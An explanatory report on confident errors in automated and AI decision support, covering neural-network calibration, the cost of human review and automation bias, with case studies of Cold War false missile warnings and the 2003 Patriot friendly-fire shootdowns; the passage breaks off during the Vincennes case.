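# Confident errors in AI and automated decision support: defence, critical infrastructure and space operations

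## What a confident error is and why it costs more

A confident error is a wrong output that a computer system presents with a high score, in assured wording, or with no sign of doubt. Such errors matter most where people or machines act on the output soon after receiving it, as in missile warning, air defence, military targeting, power-grid control and spaceflight. A confident error does more damage than one marked as uncertain because operators, procedures and other software commonly use an output's apparent certainty to determine whether anyone checks it.

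A decision-support system describes a situation or recommends an action, and a person accepts or rejects its output. An autonomous system acts on its own output without waiting for approval. The distinction can blur in practice. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, outlines a system that combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social-media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. A person still authorises the strike, but the software has already chosen and ranked the targets. If that person approves whatever is ranked first, the system is almost autonomous, because the approval step delays the strike without changing the target.

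Confidence can reach the operator as a number. An image classifier, for instance, gives each possible category a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score serves as its confidence. Wording can also convey confidence. A language model's answer reads as certain if it contains no hedges, and people rely too heavily on such answers, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

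A label can have the same effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave volunteers advice on whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They described some advisers, human and AI, as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and others as "still undergoing testing". Such a label describes the adviser's history, not the aircraft on the screen, so it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

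A confident error is hardest to notice when it takes the form of silence. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) distinguish compliance, acting on an alarm, from reliance, taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. An operator who relies on a silent alarm has no confidence score to question and cannot tell from the silence whether the alarm is working.

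### Calibration

A confidence score helps only if it matches how often the system is right, which is called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it with an example in which 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The table compares a well-calibrated system with an overconfident one, using made-up numbers.

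| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right, if well calibrated | Right, if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 90 |

Researchers reduce such a table to one figure by averaging the gap between stated and actual accuracy across the rows, weighting each row by its number of outputs. This figure is called the expected calibration error, and for the overconfident system it is 8.5 percentage points.

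Confidence scores can be accurate on average without separating right outputs from wrong ones. If nine in ten of a sensor's alerts are real, software that gives every alert a confidence score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator find the false ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between calibration and the ability to identify which individual outputs are likely to be wrong.

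Guo and colleagues compared a small neural network of a 1990s design with a much deeper modern one. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggested that this overconfidence comes from training, which lowers a penalty that depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the penalty can still fall if the probabilities move closer to 1, and a larger network has more capacity to move them. They did not claim to have established the cause. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later narrowed the finding by identifying some modern network families that are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

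Inputs unlike the training data are a harder problem. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares training to drawing a curve through a scatter of points. The curve continues through regions where there were no points, so the model produces an answer there too, with no data to keep it accurate. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high confidence in regions far from the training data. These networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, so the gap between the top raw score and the others generally keeps growing as an input moves further out, and the last step of the calculation turns a large gap into a probability close to 1.

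Lehmann and colleagues took 16 image models, fitted a simple classifier to each on clean satellite and aerial pictures, and tested the result on pictures with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean pictures to 0.34 at the third of five grades of cloud and 0.15 at the fifth, while almost every model became more overconfident. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. The team chose the constant on clean pictures, because operators seldom have labelled examples of a problem before it happens. This did not help. For the models pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, calibration error at the third grade of cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. The clouds were synthetic and the researchers did not retrain the underlying networks, so the exact figures may not carry over to a system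 in service, but overconfidence increased under all three kinds of damage.

Conditions can also change slowly. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate for critical infrastructure operators, lists model drift among the risks of putting AI into control systems. A calibration test done at installation therefore becomes outdated.

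### When a human check is worthwhile

Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* the cost of checking, in the same units as *L*. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)·*L*. With a check, only the errors it misses do harm, but someone pays *c* every time, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)·(1 − *d*)·*L* + *c*. Checking pays when this is the smaller amount, which simplifies to:

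(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* > *c*

With *L* = 1000, *c* = 50 and *d* = 0.8, an output with a stated confidence of 0.99 gives a left side of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1000 = 8. This is below 50, so the operator skips the check. But if the system is the overconfident one in the table, its outputs at 0.99 are right only 90% of the time. The left side is then 0.10 × 0.8 × 1000 = 80, and the check was needed. The operator calculated correctly but used the wrong value of *p*. Over 1,000 such outputs, skipping the check lets through 100 errors, for a total loss of 100,000. Checking them all reduces the total to 70,000, made up of 50,000 for the checks and 20,000 for the 20 errors that reviewers miss.

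The break-even point in this example is *p* = 0.9375. By a standard statistical rule, an auditor would need to check 47 outputs in a row without finding an error to conclude with 95% confidence that a system is above that point, and those outputs would have to resemble its future outputs.

It also matters whether *p* refers to a single image or a whole item. Stadelmann and colleagues describe inspection software that is right on 95% of images. If inspecting an item takes 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%.

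The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, so it can overstate the benefit of checking. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) also weighs the cost of review against the risk it removes, and says organisations should record unnecessary changes to correct outputs as a separate result. If reviewers in the example wrongly overturn 4% of correct outputs, at the same loss of 1000 each, the benefit of checking drops from 80 to 44 and no longer covers the cost.

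*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to look for errors. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while one that escapes takes 600 to deal with. Checking therefore saves time when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 once the escaped errors have to be dealt with. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7. Too much trust therefore wastes more time than too little, at least where the true error rate is well above break-even.

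Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that checked draft briefs against company filings. When he gave it an error rate that was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The reviewer was a language model with the costs written into its instructions, so the result supports the logic of Lijo's model but provides little evidence about people.

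### Why a confidence threshold lets confident errors through

Many organisations have a procedure that accepts outputs above a confidence threshold without a check and sends the rest to a person. Chow published the classic version of this rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two categories. If referring a case is weighted a fifth as heavily as an error, the software should decide alone whenever its probability for one category exceeds 0.8, whether the figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. According to work by Fumera and colleagues, described in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

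In the table, with a threshold at the break-even point of 0.9375, the overconfident system sends 300 of its 400 outputs to a person. The other 100, with a stated confidence of 0.99, go through without review, and ten of them are wrong. No reviewer sees those ten errors, so *d* is zero for them however good the reviewers are. Lehmann and colleagues found the same problem with damaged images. Setting aside the least confident tenth of outputs raised accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the damage grew worse.

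Accepting an answer because two models agree on it can also let errors through. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two language models matched merchant records, and the 367 cases that the procedure did not settle went to a review queue. The accepted results included another 46 cases in which both models wrongly answered that there was no match. Catching errors like these requires sampling the accepted outputs as well as the queued ones.

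A confidence threshold can catch errors on familiar inputs. The factory inspection system in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) refers every output with confidence below 0.90 to a person. In a test on 270 images that resembled its training images, it made two errors, both below the threshold. But the system was underconfident, since all 223 outputs between 0.60 and 0.90 were correct. As a result, a person had to look at 88% of the images.

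### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

When an output does reach a reviewer, *d* depends on how that person treats it. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

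Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Telling operators to distrust the machine is therefore not a general solution.

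Better AI can make reviewers worse at catching errors, because it makes errors rarer and, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. Pay can add to the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping them checking grows without limit as the AI improves. In the worked example, a fall in *d* from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the benefit of checking from 80 to 50, which equals the cost of the check.

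### What raises the cost

Some circumstances make any given confident error more expensive, by raising the loss, weakening the check or multiplying the mistakes.

- When an action is irreversible, as a missile launch is, finding the error afterwards recovers nothing.
- When there is little time, staff struggle to verify a recommendation independently, although studies disagree on whether time pressure in itself strengthens automation bias, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports.
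- At high volume even a better system can do more harm, since one with half the error rate and three times the cases makes 50% more errors.
- When a second system shares the first one's data or design it may repeat the error, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, the more accurate ones especially.
- When skilled staff are lost, or lose practice because a reliable AI leaves them few failures to learn from, a problem that *The Institutional Window* (2026) analyses, nobody may be left who can recognise a wrong output.

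### Rule-based software

Several of the best-documented failures involved no machine learning. The false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983, the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, the North American blackout of the same year and the loss of the Hakuto-R lunar lander in 2023 all involved software that followed rules written by engineers. Such software has no learned confidence score that could be miscalibrated. Investigators can often trace its failures to a particular rule, setting or faulty component, as official inquiries did in detail in these cases. This is much harder to do with a neural network.

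The difference matters less to the people who receive the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks, involving automation without AI, that users overlook problems the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the case of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. Those relying on the system's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong, despite substantial evidence of faults.

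## False missile warnings that people caught, 1979 to 1983

Between 1979 and 1983, early-warning computers in the United States and the Soviet Union several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Officers rejected every warning. The computers were all rule-based, and they presented false attacks just as they would have presented real ones. The Soviet case is the most famous, but the American cases are much better documented.

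### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension, with the United States about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. The bunker received signals from Oko, a system of nine satellites that watched US intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fields. According to the website Russia Matters, one satellite signalled a launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more launches. The system sent the alerts to the Soviet General Staff automatically, and Petrov had ten minutes to judge whether an attack was under way. He called the next command centre up the chain and insisted that the alarm was false.

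In a 2015 interview with *TIME*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Stanislav Petrov said the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty". But he had put the chances that the warnings were real at 50-50.

He rejected them mainly because he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellite system. Text that the military networking site RallyPoint copied from Wikipedia adds that he thought the message had passed through 30 layers of verification too quickly. If all 30 layers used the same satellite data, they were not independent checks, because a fault in that data could pass every one of them.

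Both accounts mention that ground radar showed nothing, but it may have been too early for radar to detect missiles. American radars of the period gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack and satellites 25 to 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). If Soviet radars were similar, real missiles would have appeared on radar ten minutes or more after the satellite alarm, about when Petrov's time ran out. So the blank radar screens may have confirmed his report rather than prompted it.

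The usual explanation for the alarm, which also appears on RallyPoint, is a rare alignment between the satellites' orbits and sunlight on high clouds above North Dakota. Soviet engineers later corrected the problem by comparing the signals with those of a satellite in a different orbit.

Most of this story, including the computer's certainty, Petrov's estimate of the odds and his reasons, depends on interviews he gave long afterwards. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) notes that the *Washington Post* published an account in 1999. The *TIME* interview came 16 years after that. There is no particular reason to disbelieve Petrov, and a semi-official Russian account does record a serious false alarm in 1983, although it gives the month as July. It also says that the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

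### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, combined satellite and radar data. It sent its analysis to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning display. The main official account is a memo from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that they were false. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. SAC and the Pentagon received some of this sensor data directly, and officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. Brown wrote that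 officials judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

Ten fighters took off in response to the alarm, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' blog post *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that nuclear bomber crews also went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Robert Gates, later a CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him he had been one minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems had reported no launches.

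Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get one for lack of funds, the National Security Archive recounts. The Air Force installed a separate test facility afterwards for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip in the communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) explains that the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote the report after investigating the alarms for the Armed Services Committee.

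At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes into the incident, 200 missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display, followed by 220 more that had supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The duty officer there convened a conference of the command posts and then raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders. In response, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

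NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again, and that alert lasted 17 minutes.

Officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles, because its data came by another route. Its staff could therefore deny that there was an attack, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line checks. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any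 indication of an attack, but under most conditions now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

### Why a warning of a rare event is usually false

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that the command posts held from January 1979 to June 1980 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. None of the detections was an attack. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector would produce more false alarms than real ones.

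Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack (*A*) once there has been a warning (*W*):

P(*A* | *W*) = P(*W* | *A*)·P(*A*) / [P(*W* | *A*)·P(*A*) + P(*W* | no *A*)·P(no *A*)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. The chance that a warning is real is then:

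(0.999 × 0.00001) / (0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0099

About 1% of the system's warnings would be real. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect nearly all of them, but it would also give about 10,000 false alarms. It would still be right on 99.9% of days.

If a reliability rating measures only how closely a signal resembles a missile launch, it does not account for how rare attacks are. An officer who read a 99.9% rating as the chance of an attack would make the mistake described in the previous section, where an operator used the wrong value of *p*.

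The chance that a warning is real depends heavily on the prior, which is the chance of an attack before the warning. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the prior at 1 in 1,000 per day. The same warning would then have a 50% chance of being real, which was also Petrov's estimate. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous during a crisis, when officers have the most reason to believe it.

Adding a second sensor changes the result more than improving the first one would. Suppose that a radar confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false satellite alarm in 1,000. A radar confirmation then raises the chance of an attack from the 1% above to 91%, while a blank radar screen lowers it to about 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the two systems' errors are independent. If a simulated attack gets into a computer that feeds both displays, the second warning leaves the chance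 at about 1%.

Even a 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies precautions that are easy to reverse, such as having bomber crews start their engines. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter that Strategic Air Command no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to raise their alert status on any missile warning, however unlikely an attack seemed. When warning forces in a particular region, the US military still accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert them, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026).

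### How much human judgment contributed

In the same memo, Brown expressed confidence that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause. The record is too short to support this. By the statistical rule used for the auditor in the previous section, 147 evaluations without a disastrous mistake are still compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. Also, because no attack came, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have had the same perfect record.

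A week earlier, Brown had told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one, according to the Department of Defense memo. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

In the American cases, the false warnings were caught mainly because the sensor data was correct, though officers had to check it and believe it over NORAD's display. Their procedures continued even after they had done so. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified records, dates NORAD's first "all clear" on 3 June to three minutes after the first false display. The Pentagon's duty officer still convened the Threat Assessment Conference 21 minutes after that. Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew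 there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation far too generous, noting that SAC alerted its crews again on 6 June, when everybody knew the system was producing errors. It also suggests that if the display were an AI-generated assessment, a call to NORAD might not settle the matter, because the staff there might not know how the software had reached it.

People also had time to check these warnings, whereas an air-defence crew can have less than one minute. Even so, the 3 June alarm took 32 minutes to resolve, longer than the roughly 30-minute flight of an ICBM, and a submarine-launched missile can arrive much sooner. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reported that on 3 October 1979 a radar on the US West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The radar had detected a rocket body about to fall out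 of orbit. William Odom, a White House military aide, had joined the emergency call at four in the morning and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022).

The false warnings of 1980 and 1983 were also implausible, because the first showed erratic numbers of missiles and the second showed only five. The alarm of November 1979 came closest to testing how people respond to a plausible false attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a display that looked like an all-out attack and appeared at four command posts at once. NORAD's staff did not recognise it as false from the display alone, and fighters took off. The satellite and radar displays were blank, which showed that the alarm was false.

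On 15 March 1980, four months later, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one appeared to threaten North America. If the test data had entered the system that night, the satellite displays would have shown real launches instead of being blank. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that such a coincidence, or a serious political crisis, could have led officers to launch bombers or worse.

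If the satellites had falsely shown several hundred missiles in 1983, Petrov would have lost his main reason for doubt. The satellites could not have corrected their own error, and radar evidence would have arrived late, so he might well have confirmed the attack. But this would probably not have started a war, because at least three higher levels of command still had to assess the warning. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after absorbing a strike, so a false warning could at most have led to a preliminary order to make them ready. Any launch would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The United States had less of this protection, because in the late 1970s its war plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way. The nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair believed this weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

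## The Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen. The crews had about a minute at most to decide, and much less to check against than the officers who rejected the false missile warnings, who had several minutes and a second set of sensors. Like the warning computers, Patriot used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

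### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where a small crew watches the display. The software follows each object on the radar as a "track" and assigns it to a category, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters).

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, is the main public source on how the Patriot system identified targets. The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A ground station or aircraft sends this signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted version,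 Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either.

The crew saw the classification as a symbol on the radar display. A symbol shows a category but not how certain the classification is, so a track that barely met the criteria would look the same as one that met them easily.

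Patriot was a decision-support system in semi-automatic mode, when an operator had to authorise firing, and an autonomous system in automatic mode, when it fired unless an operator stopped it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He thought the mode unsuitable for the lower atmosphere, where tracks are more ambiguous, and early Army guidance told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles are too fast for a person to direct each step of an engagement, and Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. By 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to a study of automation bias by Kahn and colleagues.

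In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, although crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot crews wrongly engaged two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. These two errors still made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, though they would have made up only 0.2% if Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all. The board considered Patriot's largely automatic procedure necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

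### The RAF Tornado, 23 March 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal but received no reply, and the crew fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

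The RAF board found several faults behind the decision:

- Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them very broad. The board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply. It had passed a ground check before the flight, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the aircrew did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.
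- The battery's equipment for Mode 4 was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and so lacked a full picture of the airspace.

The software had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so the crew's use of it to confirm the classification was not an independent check. Loading the Mode 1 codes would have helped only if the Tornado's transponder could still answer in that mode, which a complete loss of power would have prevented.

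The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says the crew had less than ten seconds. The board's figure seems more reliable because its members had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The longer estimate also makes the loss look more avoidable, since a minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery.

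US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted them among the causes because they were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

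### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check the target again.

By Hawley's account, the safeguard failed on 2 April when radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. He either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile near the expected point and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The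 interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

Central Command announced that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its summary did not explain the mistake, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In Central Command's version, the software misclassified a real aircraft, whereas in Hawley's it tracked a missile that did not exist. Hawley's account is probably closer to what happened, because he had read documents from the official inquiries and he explains how the interceptor reached the jet. In either version, the agreement of two batteries was weak evidence that the target was a missile, because they used the same kind of radar and software and the same fault could mislead both.

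An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the *Washington Post* that he did not hold the soldiers responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

The standby order had put a person back into the firing decision, but it could work only if that person knew that changing the status to "ready" would cause the system to fire.

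### Why the crews deferred to the system

In 2004 the head of the Army's air-defence centre, Major General Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

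They traced the problem to well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but its developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not cover it. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes, but Hawley points out that nobody tested whether they could. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question".

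The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews, often giving key positions to inexperienced soldiers. The training consisted largely of what an Army board called "rote drills", with little practice in judging doubtful tracks. Hawley concluded that a poorly trained crew makes any automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. In 1992 he had written a paper warning of such problems, but the Army did not act on it. After the war, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

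Hawley had a stake in an explanation he had proposed 11 years earlier, but others came to similar conclusions. The RAF board found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

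Trust in the software only partly explains the attacks. Petrov in 1983 could see that five missiles made an odd first strike, but the Patriot crew had no such clue in the Tornado's track. The Defense Science Board identified two other shortfalls besides the automatic procedure: Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". A more sceptical crew would have been more willing to wait, which might have saved the Tornado, but it would still have had little evidence to examine.

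### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, made the first change. After the second loss, it barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Units often cannot get permission in time to intercept a ballistic missile, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

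The U.S. Army (2004) said it had changed Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question a classification. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. In 2017, however, he wrote that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient.

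The Army also tried out a new command centre, modelled on those of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to make firing decisions. When soldiers tested the centre and new software in 2006, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common. Hawley's team had warned that the soldiers were not properly trained for the test, so the results are weak evidence of whether the new centre could work with a skilled crew.

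### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as a case of a crew overriding a correct identification by Aegis, which would make it the opposite of the Patriot cases.

The official record does not support that description. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, which was the crew's job. Aegis did record the airliner's position, height, speed and IFF signals, and its tapes show a steady climb and a Mode III code of 6760, which the airport tower had assigned.

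The crew made two errors. First, an operator briefly picked up a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, which was also a military airfield. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner automatically. The "F-14" label in Aegis came from the crew, who entered it after he announced an F-14.

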